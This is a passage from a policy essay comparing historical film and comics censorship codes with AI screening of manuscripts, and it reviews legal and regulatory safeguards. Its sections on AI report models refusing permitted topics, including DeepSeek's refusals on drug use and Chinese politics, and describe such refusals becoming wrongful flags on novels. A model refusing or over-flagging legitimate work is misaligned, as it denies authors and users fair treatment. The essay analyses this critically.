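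The case of *The Mad Dog of Europe* doesn't settle the matter because too many people opposed the film. Al Rosen, who owned the rights, testified that Mayer had turned it down because "we have terrific income in Germany". But Rosen was suing Mayer's company at the time, and Urwand himself thinks the studios were no longer making money in Germany and were only hoping to. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish organization, also opposed the film, and nearly everyone who reviewed the script expected a bad picture.

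The studios that left Germany provide a better test. Warner Bros., Universal, Columbia and RKO had pulled out by mid-1934, while MGM, Paramount and Fox stayed. If the German market had been the main obstacle, the first four should soon have begun making anti-Nazi films, but Warner's *Confessions of a Nazi Spy* didn't appear until 1939. That delay favours Doherty's explanation, since Breen's office and the fear of antisemitism affected every studio. It isn't conclusive, because some executives also worried about losing any country that Hitler might invade.

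Gyssling is documented to have influenced particular films, but not to have controlled Hollywood. The word "fairly" may have helped Germany more than Gyssling did, because it let Breen enforce a foreign government's wishes while applying a neutral rule.

### Did the comics publishers write rules against a rival?

John Goldwater, the president of the Comics Magazine Association of America, was also co-publisher of Archie Comics, which had little to lose from a ban on horror, while EC's best sellers were horror and crime. The association's *Comics Code* (1954) banned "horror" and "terror" from titles and prohibited "crime" from appearing alone on a cover or in letters much larger than the other words.

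These rules affected many publishers besides EC. Jamie Coville's annotations to the text list the titles that each clause affected. The ban on "horror" affected six publishers, and the ban on "terror" affected others, including Marvel and Harvey. The rules on "crime" seem to have been aimed mainly at Lev Gleason, who published *Crime Does Not Pay*, a leading title in that genre.

That makes a plot against EC less likely, but a rule can favour publishers with a broad range of titles over those with a narrow one even if nobody designed it to. Under the Code, Marvel and Harvey could drop a few titles and carry on with the rest, and by the late 1970s the only active members left were Marvel, Harvey, Archie and DC. The historian Amy Kiste Nyberg reports that several other companies folded in the 1950s, partly because of the Code.

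The famous quarrel over EC's black astronaut is weak evidence of bias because Nyberg found three versions of it. In one, Charles Murphy, who ran the Code office, gave way when Gaines threatened to sue. In another, Gaines printed the story with the seal without Murphy's approval. In the third, Murphy objected to the robots because he believed only humans could think.

Publishers also paid Murphy's salary. They had advertised $40,000 a year, a sum meant to make their "czar" hard to bribe, but paid him $14,000, according to *"Operation Clean-Up" and After*. No evidence suggests that anyone bribed him, but an official paid this way was in a weak position to defy his employers.

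Some publishers also had a stake in distribution. Shooter (2011), in *Comic Book Distribution*, recalls that in the mid-1960s one parent company owned both DC and Independent News, which distributed both DC's and Marvel's comics. Distributors paid advances on expected sales, so Marvel depended on a rival's sister company for cash as well as delivery. That gave DC's owner considerable power over Marvel, though Shooter's account doesn't show that it used the Code to exert that power.

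Distribution problems could also ruin a publisher independently of the Code. *Newsstand Period 1922 - 1955*, a comics-history page, notes that American News, which handled about 300 comic titles, shrank from a national distributor to a regional one in 1955, after the government attacked its control of newsstands. Its publishers had to find another distributor in the same year the seal came in. Dell, the largest publisher, never joined the association, which is hard to explain if the Code was a tool of the largest firms.

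The clearest sign of one firm's influence came after the association began to revise the Code in 1982. Most members were content with the 1971 version, but DC called it an embarrassment and said it was thinking of dropping the seal. The association then drafted the broad principles DC wanted and put the specific rules in a separate document that it refused to publish. Gaines had tried to stay out in 1954 and had to give in, but by the time DC made its threat, specialist shops were selling comics without the seal, so DC could realistically leave.

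### Censorship as a reward

*Censorship as Reward* (Esberg 2020) examined all 8,000 films that censors reviewed during Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile. The censors mostly banned films for sex, gore and breaches of Catholic morality, rather than for threatening the regime. Esberg argues that the regime was using the bans to reward its supporters, particularly conservative Catholic groups.

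Esberg counted the keywords that IMDb's users had attached to each film and grouped them by theme. Moral taboos, for example, included abortion, homosexuality and suicide. She then fitted an equation of this form:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,k + \text{controls}$$

$p$ is the chance of a ban, $k$ is the number of keywords on a theme, and $b$ measures how much each keyword matters. The study's *Supplementary Appendix for Pop Culture Censorship & Authoritarian Stability* (2020) gives the values of $b$ used to calculate the last column of this table.

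| Theme | Share banned, 1970–73 | Share banned, 1974–89 | Chance of a ban with five keywords, if it is 10% with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral taboos | 2.8% | 11.9% | 23% |
| Gore | 2.3% | 12.1% | 20% |
| Sexual content | 3.9% | 13.2% | 14% |
| Politics | 1.3% | 7.2% | 11% (not significant) |

The middle columns complicate the argument. Political films were less likely to be banned than the others, but their ban rate rose more than fivefold, at least as steeply as the rate for gory films. The censors did care about politics, mainly in the regime's first five years or so.

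The best evidence on staffing comes from the individual votes of Chile's censors. Those appointed by the Education Ministry, which had the closest links to the conservative Catholic organization Opus Dei, voted for tighter restrictions than their colleagues. Censors from the armed forces were more likely to vote to ban political films and somewhat less likely to vote to ban other films. All the censors worked under the same rules, so whoever chose them influenced what Chileans could see. The comparison covers only about twenty censors, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

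It is harder to establish whether the bans were a reward, because the regime could have got the same votes by simply appointing people who sincerely hated such films. Esberg replies that bans became much rarer after democracy returned in 1990. Human Rights Watch's *Film Censorship* reports that the council still had its 1974 structure years later, and that the law still allowed bans on ideological grounds, though the council no longer imposed them. Chilean society was changing too, but it is reasonable to conclude that the council's decisions depended more on who was in power than on the written rules.

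### What Hollywood changed for China

In 1994 China let in ten foreign films a year, which its censors chose. It raised the quota to twenty in 2001 and in 2012 agreed to admit more films in formats such as 3D and IMAX. By 2015 it accounted for 18% of the world's box office, so studios had a strong reason to make films its censors would admit.

Konrad Adler and Simon Fuchs studied American films released internationally between 2004 and 2019. According to the Atlanta Fed's summary of their work, studios responded to the 2012 agreement by making more sequels, remakes, spin-offs and science fiction, and by putting less money into comedies and R-rated films. Chinese censorship may well explain the reduced spending on R-rated films, but it is a poor explanation for the reduced spending on comedies, which probably fell because jokes are hard to carry across cultures. Adler and Fuchs think studios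 were trying to please audiences as well as officials.

Hermosilla, Gutiérrez-Navratil and Prieto-Rodríguez (2017), in *Can Emerging Markets Tilt Global Product Design?*, separated the two by studying the skin colour of film stars, which censors were unlikely to check but audiences might care about. Many Chinese consumers prefer pale skin, as the huge market for whitening creams suggests. The researchers ranked about 3,300 films by how likely each was to be shown in China, with expensive 3D action films near the top and cheap horror near the bottom. Among the top tenth, pale-skinned stars appeared about 8% more often after 2012, mostly because studios cast more pale actresses.

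Studios can change films everywhere to suit a large market, even if no censor asks them to and no one has captured a screening body, so some of what critics blame on Beijing's officials may be ordinary salesmanship. On political subjects, though, studios do have officials to fear. Urwand stresses that "China isn't Nazi Germany", but he doesn't expect Hollywood to make a strongly anti-Chinese film while it wants to sell films in China.

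### Who holds the levers of AI screening?

Lawmakers have the best-documented influence over AI screening. Eksmo-AST built its software around Russia's bans, and a school administrator in Iowa based questions to ChatGPT on the state's definition of a forbidden book. Governments can also regulate the models directly. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", which makes the developer responsible for its model's output.

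The person who writes the prompt has much of the power that Lord and Quigley had, and needs far less support to get it. The activist who published the BLOCKADE scanner wrote the standard that school books shouldn't offend conservative values into a file that any school could run, without having to persuade an industry to accept it. This rule-writing is openly partisan, and it becomes capture if a district treats the scores as a measure of suitability for children.

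Vendors that sell compliance can give outside groups influence over screening without the customer noticing. Bookmarked's chief executive has admitted that the company used campaigners' lists. Its software turned their objections into warnings on a librarian's screen, so the campaigners didn't have to organize a boycott or win a seat on a school board. Vendors may also exaggerate risks to keep customers worried; they have a motive to, but this is only a possibility.

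The company that trains the model can train it to avoid chosen topics, a form of control with no close equivalent in the older systems. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched for the topics that several models refuse to discuss. On a model whose training data are public, the search found 31 of the 36 topics its makers had trained it to avoid, so the method works reasonably well.

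Three of the other models were built on Meta's Llama. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained one of them further, and that model either refused to discuss subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party or followed the party's line on them. The American company Perplexity had retrained a DeepSeek model to remove that censorship. The forbidden topics therefore depended on which company had trained the model last.

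Beyond Chinese politics, DeepSeek's version also refused requests about drug use that the original Llama, Perplexity's version and Anthropic's Claude Haiku answered. A publisher screening *Low Water* might hit this problem if its software expects a score for each passage and the model declines to discuss the heroin dose. Whoever built the software has to decide whether a refusal counts as a pass or a flag. If it counts as a flag, the publisher may turn down the novel because of the model developer's caution, and the report will look as if the book had broken the publisher's own rule.

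That is only a possible outcome. Rager and colleagues measured what models refuse to discuss, not how they judge manuscripts, and a model might refuse to write about a subject but still judge a novel about it fairly. Developers have also released newer models since then.

Developers can also influence decisions when the model answers normally. The publisher's rule against encouraging drug use doesn't define "encourage", so the model applies whatever sense of the word it picked up in training, much as Breen decided what "fairly" meant. Developers' published policies on model behavior are general and can't define every such word. Rager and colleagues note that outsiders mostly can't see the examples that shape a model's judgment or the detailed policies behind them, even for many models whose weights anyone can download.

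This influence can reach thousands of publishers, schools and platforms, most of which the developer may never have heard of. Suppose a developer makes its model slightly more cautious about drugs to avoid bad publicity, and the model then wrongly flags one more in every hundred acceptable manuscripts. If 1,000 publishers each use it to screen 1,000 acceptable manuscripts a year, they will wrongly flag 10,000 more each year. Lord, Breen and Goldwater meant to change films and comics, but a company could reshape what people read as a side effect of protecting its chatbot's reputation.

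Models' over-strict French film ratings suggest that they already apply some foreign standards. This bias is documented, but there is no sign that anyone intended it. Deliberate control of a model's political answers is also documented, in the case of DeepSeek. There seems to be no known case of a developer tuning a model to favour particular publishers or exclude particular books.

### Changing the rule without a vote

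The comics publishers had to agree on changes to their Code. After Marvel asked to run its *Spider-Man* story about drugs, their association drafted revisions in December 1970, and the members agreed to adopt them from 1 February 1971. Any publisher could read the new wording and knew when it would take effect.

If a publisher rents a model, its standard can change even when nobody edits the prompt. For example, the developer might release a new version that scores the dose in *Low Water* at 0.66 instead of 0.74, and the dreamy paragraph about the brother's calm at 0.72 instead of 0.38. With the threshold still at 0.7, the editor would now receive the paragraph but not the dose. The new model may be better on average, and the developer may have changed it to improve the code it writes.

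Technical changes can alter what models refuse. Perplexity tested its retrained model and found it free of political censorship. But when Rager and colleagues examined a compressed version, the kind companies use to save money on hardware, it again refused questions in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, though nobody had retrained it to do so. A publisher that switched to the compressed version would have had no reason to expect these refusals.

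## Which safeguards limited censorship boards, and would they limit models?

American film censorship boards lost most of their power once courts made refusing a film burdensome for the censor. Models have made refusing a work very easy, so a similar rule could limit them. In the United States, however, it would bind only governments, and most AI screening is private. Ratings, appeals, human review and audits can all apply to private screening. How well they work depends largely on what the screener records and who may see those records.

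### What the courts demanded of film censors

The Supreme Court gave films free-speech protection in 1952, in the case over *The Miracle*, but it didn't abolish censorship boards. It held that films need not follow exactly the same rules as other kinds of expression. In 1962, Kansas, New York, Maryland, Virginia and a few cities still had boards, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*.

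That year Ronald Freedman, who owned a theatre in Baltimore, decided to test the law by showing a French film, *Revenge at Daybreak*, without submitting it to Maryland's board. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but it prosecuted him anyway and won. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. A state could still require films in advance, but only under these conditions:

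- The censor has to prove that the law doesn't protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's system met none of them. The board had no deadline, and an exhibitor had to sue to reverse a refusal. In the only reported case with dates, the first court took four months to rule, and the film's final victory on appeal took six. The state's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, but few people sued. The justices explained that an exhibitor might earn too little from one film to justify a lawsuit, and that a distributor could skip Maryland and show the film elsewhere. Russian publishers make a similar calculation when a book is probably legal but sells slowly.

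The *Freedman* rules moved the cost of going to court to the censor, who would have to sue over every film he wanted to stop. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rules to Chicago, where American film censorship had begun, and found that the city's system failed to meet them. Justice Douglas had wanted to go further in 1965 and forbid film censorship altogether, no matter how quickly the censors acted.

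A state board that used a model would easily meet the deadline, but it would struggle to prove its case. A score of 0.74 for the heroin dose in *Low Water* is only an estimate, and a judge would want to know how the scene fits into the rest of the novel. The imaginary publisher's model flagged 585 manuscripts, 495 of them wrongly. A board with that model would have to bring 585 lawsuits and ought to lose 495 of them, so it would soon flag fewer books. The *Freedman* rules would therefore restrict a model more than they restricted Maryland's censors, who could never have refused so many works.

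### Why private screening mostly escapes

The First Amendment restrains governments, so private censors like Breen's office and the Comics Code office never had to prove anything to a judge. It also protects a publisher's choice of what to print, so a law that made publishers go to court before rejecting a novel would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

But governments can't always avoid the rules by acting through private companies. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. Its notices mentioned that the police also had the lists and that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions. Distributors withdrew the books, and four publishers sued. The state conceded that several of the listed publications weren't legally obscene. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this "informal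 censorship" was unconstitutional, although the commission had never banned a book.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the justices unanimously applied the same principle to a New York financial regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that she had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns. The Court held that officials may criticize a group and urge others to avoid it, but may not force them to by threatening legal trouble.

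So an American official who threatened a developer to make its model stricter about some subject would probably break the law, but the threat would be hard to discover. Rhode Island's notices were on paper and named the books, so the publishers knew whom to sue. If a developer quietly made its model more cautious after a phone call, thousands of publishers might reject more novels about that subject, and authors would have no reason to suspect an official.

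Whether *Bantam Books* applies also depends on who sends the list. When Bookmarked passed campaigners' lists to school librarians, the campaigners were exercising their own right to free speech. The Texas lieutenant governor's threat to cut school funding over 2,266 books looks more like Rhode Island's notices. But the ruling doesn't obviously cover him, because he was threatening school districts, which are part of the state, and removing a book from a school library doesn't stop shops from selling it.

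### What ratings freed, and what they didn't

Hollywood replaced its Code with ratings in 1968, initially G for everyone, M for mature audiences, R for restricted and X for adults only. Studios no longer needed an office to approve their stories. *Midnight Cowboy*, a film about a male prostitute in New York, came out the next year with an X rating and won the Academy Award for best picture.

Studios still face pressure to cut films. NC-17, which replaced X in 1990, shrinks a film's audience so much that studios often re-edit to get an R, as Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie explain in *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* A studio can also lose money with a G, because audiences assume the film is for small children. PG-13, introduced in 1984, is the most profitable rating and accounted for 48% of American box-office takings between 1995 and 2020.

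A rating board can also favour the industry that runs it. Cusumano and colleagues cite one study that found more gun violence in PG-13 films than in R-rated ones. Another found that the American board gives violent films with teenage appeal milder ratings than government boards abroad do. Milder ratings would suit the studios, though they may also reflect more relaxed American attitudes to violence.

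A model could make it much more common to cut films to get a particular rating. The American board's panel of paid parents works in secret, so a studio has to guess where the line is and pay for each new edit. With a model trained on past ratings, a writer could test fifty versions of a scene in an afternoon and keep the strongest one that still scores PG-13, and the others would never be filmed. The same model would at least let an independent producer find out where the line is, which the big studios already know from experience.

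### Reasons and appeals

Breen gave producers reasons by letter. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to do something similar. Under *Article 17*, a platform must tell users what it did to their post and why, which facts it relied on and whether it used automation. Users can then complain to the platform. Qualified staff must supervise its decision, which must be made "not solely on the basis of automated means", according to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. If the complaint fails, users can go to an independent dispute body. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

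These rights matter mainly against platforms' own rules. According to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, covers the year to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report* (2026) and gives newer totals in *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Automattic's *Report Appeals* covers complaints to Tumblr, its blogging platform.

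| Who reviewed the decision | Cases reviewed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms, on users' complaints (European Commission) | 165 million | 30% |
| Tumblr, first half of 2025, without duplicates (Automattic) | 6,215 | 52% |
| Dispute body, removed posts, year to March 2026 (Appeals Centre Europe) | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Dispute body, suspended accounts, same year (Appeals Centre Europe) | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
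| Dispute body, all types, year to September 2026 (Appeals Centre Europe) | Not stated | 74% |

The table shows that decisions change quite often on review, but it doesn't give the platforms' error rates. People who persist as far as a dispute body may have better cases than those who give up sooner. Many of the dispute body's cases also concern posts that a platform left up, which push the overall figure higher.

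The bigger problem is that the dispute body often doesn't receive the disputed content. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe decided 72% of its cases in the user's favour by default because the platform hadn't sent the content, and platforms may ignore these decisions. In the period covered by its next report, it asked Google for more than 850 items and received two.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the dispute bodies' reports. TikTok ended up following about 90% of the recommendations from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, while Meta followed about 13%. Fewer than 7% of people who complained about Meta got what they wanted. The writers work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software, so they would like platforms to cooperate more, but the gap between TikTok and Meta is too wide for that to explain.

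Appeals can work when the platform takes part. In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The dispute body recommended restoring the photograph for adults only, and Meta did so in March. The process took about three months, almost as long as Maryland's first court took to rule on a film.

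The European Commission also has some power to force improvement. In October 2025 it raised concerns about how Facebook and Instagram handle complaints, and Meta offered changes. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made those changes legally binding and gave Meta four months to make them, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

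None of this helps a novelist whose book a publisher rejects. The Act covers online services, and its strictest rules apply to those that reach a tenth of the EU's population every month. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to that group in August 2026 as a search engine. If an editor asks ChatGPT to summarize *Low Water* and then rejects the novel, the author has no right to see the summary or even to learn that it exists.

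### Does a human reviewer make a difference?

Nearly all publishers and platforms promise that a person stays involved, but they mean very different things by it. A model might, for example, rank a manuscript called *Low Water* last.

| Promise | Would a person have to read *Low Water*? |
|---|---|
| The Yale Review: human editors select everything it publishes | Arguably, since rejecting is part of selecting |
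| Journal publishers: AI is never the sole decider | No, a glance at the ranking would do |
| Eksmo: editors decide on what the software flags | No, unless the software flags it, and then perhaps only the flagged passages |
| The Digital Services Act: qualified staff supervise complaint decisions | It doesn't apply, and even on platforms the answer is disputed |

People disagree about whether the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a person to review every complaint. Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) argues that people must supervise the system that handles complaints but needn't review each one. Griffin and Stallman, who wrote the article, think this is also the better policy. They cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer, and expect overworked moderators to approve whatever the software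 decided. They would rather have a smaller, better-paid staff study representative samples of decisions and correct the system, and keep individual review for serious cases such as closing an account.

Their point about scale is weaker than it sounds. They note that YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in three months. If 1% of those removals led to complaints and a reviewer spent two minutes on each, the work would take about 387,000 hours, or some 800 full-time staff, which Google could afford. Their point about deference is stronger, because more staff wouldn't fix it. Sampling also leaves authors whose posts aren't in the sample without a second review.

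There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers overrule a screening model. People in New Braunfels rejected about half of what the software flagged, and 73% of ICLR conference reviewers who received a model's suggestions left their reviews unchanged. But these rates don't show whether reviewers defer to a model unless we also know how often it was wrong. At the imaginary publisher, 495 of 585 flags are mistakes, so a careful reviewer would overrule the model 85% of the time. A reviewer who overruled it 20% of the time would seem independent but would reject at least 378 acceptable manuscripts.

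A publisher could measure how much reviewers defer to the software by attaching flags to a random half of a set of old manuscripts whose fate is already settled. Reviewers who hadn't seen the manuscripts before would then judge them all. If they rejected 10% of the unflagged manuscripts and 40% of the flagged ones, the flags would have raised the rejection rate by 30 percentage points. Deference would also depend on who bears the risk. The Russian editor who signed a document accepting liability has a good reason to agree with the software even when she thinks it is wrong.

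Kettemann, Mosene and colleagues (2025) propose stricter safeguards in *Strengthening Trust*, a voluntary code for platforms. Moderators would have a stop button, and platforms would publish a register of automated decisions with the thresholds used to make them. Software would have to refer a post to a person whenever it contains irony, ambiguous language, disputed religious symbols or sensitive politics.

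Applied to publishing, that last rule would keep models from deciding on nearly any serious novel. But the code relies on software to spot the posts that need human review, and a model that misses the irony in the dealer's speech in *Low Water* won't flag it for a person to check.

### What outsiders can check

The EU also requires outside checks. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit of their compliance with the Digital Services Act and publish it within three months of receiving it, as the European Ombudsman notes. They must also publish moderation data twice a year, and did so in a common format for the first time in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call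 the audits and risk reports lengthy and hard to understand. Their publication, Tech Policy Press, has built a public library that an AI assistant can search.

A compliance audit doesn't establish whether a model judges works correctly. To test that, an auditor could keep a fixed set of works, agree with a panel of readers on the right answer for each, and run the set through the model every month. The works would have to be unpublished, since models may recognize published ones, and secret, since a vendor could otherwise tune the model to pass.

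The set would also have to be large. Suppose it holds 200 harmless manuscripts and the screener normally flags ten of them. If a new version of the model flagged twenty, the auditor would notice. But if the false positive rate rose only from 5% to 6%, the auditor would expect just two more flags, which could easily be chance. Detecting that rise reliably would take around 2,000 manuscripts. In the earlier example of 1,000 publishers, a one-point rise led to 10,000 more wrong flags a year.

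The older censors left better evidence than one might expect. Historians know that Breen's office worried about gallows and the word "lousy" in *His Girl Friday* because the letters survive. The Comics Code office kept every approved page on microfilm. Both offices kept their files to run the business, not to help scholars, but Maltby's account of what happened before 1934 would have been impossible without such files.

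An AI screener could keep a much fuller record at almost no cost, including the prompt, the model's version, the score for each passage, the threshold and the person who made the final decision. Few operators seem to publish any of this. Eksmo-AST has released counts of checks, but most book publishers won't say whether they use AI. Even large platforms sometimes tell Appeals Centre Europe that they can't find the post that got an account suspended.

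Authors have good reasons not to want publishers to store rejected manuscripts, but publishers don't need to. The author has a copy, so a dated log with the prompt and model version would in principle let someone repeat the test. People can still read a letter from 1939, but they can't repeat a model's decision once the developer has withdrawn that version.

### Could competition do the job?

The film and comics codes weakened when works could reach the public without a seal. Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make deals that restrict trade, helped make that possible in film. It also ended a third code, which American broadcasters had for television from 1952. That code covered programmes and advertising and capped the minutes of advertising. The Justice Department sued, arguing that the cap restricted competition, and the broadcasters' association dropped the code as part of the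 settlement.

Antitrust law would probably do little to limit a shared model. The broadcasters had made an agreement, which the government could challenge, but ten publishers that each decide to rent the same model may reject the same novels without having agreed on anything. An author's main alternative would then be self-publishing.

### The case for letting industries police themselves

Several scholars defend self-regulation, and their case is better than the history of the codes might suggest. In *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon*, Minow and Minow argue that companies know their own business, can change rules quickly and are more likely to act than a divided Congress. Newton Minow once ran the agency that regulates American broadcasting, and both authors warn that government rules could suppress speech. They cite a survey in which 47% of Americans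 wanted independent boards to review social media companies' content decisions, 18% preferred the companies themselves and 5% the federal government. They concede that self-regulation tends to favour established firms over newcomers.

Cusumano and colleagues think self-regulation works best when a few similar firms share an interest, can monitor each other and face a credible threat of regulation. They compare two American industries after serious accidents. The nuclear companies were few and alike, and a strong regulator backed their scheme. They formed a body widely credited with making plants safer. The chemical industry had many more firms, weaker monitoring and a less united regulator, and its programme mostly failed.

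Cusumano and colleagues' best example of self-regulation in entertainment is video games. In 1993 senators told the industry to police itself or face legislation, and it set up a rating board that can fine a company up to $1 million for hiding content from its raters. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission judged the game industry's code stronger than those of the film and music industries. Cusumano and colleagues also count the Production Code as a partial success, because New York's censors found 70% fewer problem films in 1940 than in 1934.

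The fall in problem films is a weak point in the argument, because it means that the studios satisfied the censors and doesn't count the women and workers who disappeared from leading roles over the same years. State pressure is plainly useful for factory safety, but in books and films self-regulation works through the threat of censorship, and an industry can easily become stricter than any law a court would have upheld. The American senators of 1993 never had to show that a court would allow the law they were threatening.

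The defence is more convincing for rules about how companies screen works than for rules about what works may contain. Publishers could agree to tell authors when a model has assessed their work, to read a sample of what it rejects and to publish how often it was wrong. They could do this without agreeing on whether works may depict heroin or vampires. But by Cusumano and colleagues' conditions, publishers are poor candidates, because they are numerous and varied and no regulator is pressing them. The few companies that build the leading models fit the conditions much better, so they could probably enforce a code, whether it protected authors or restricted them.
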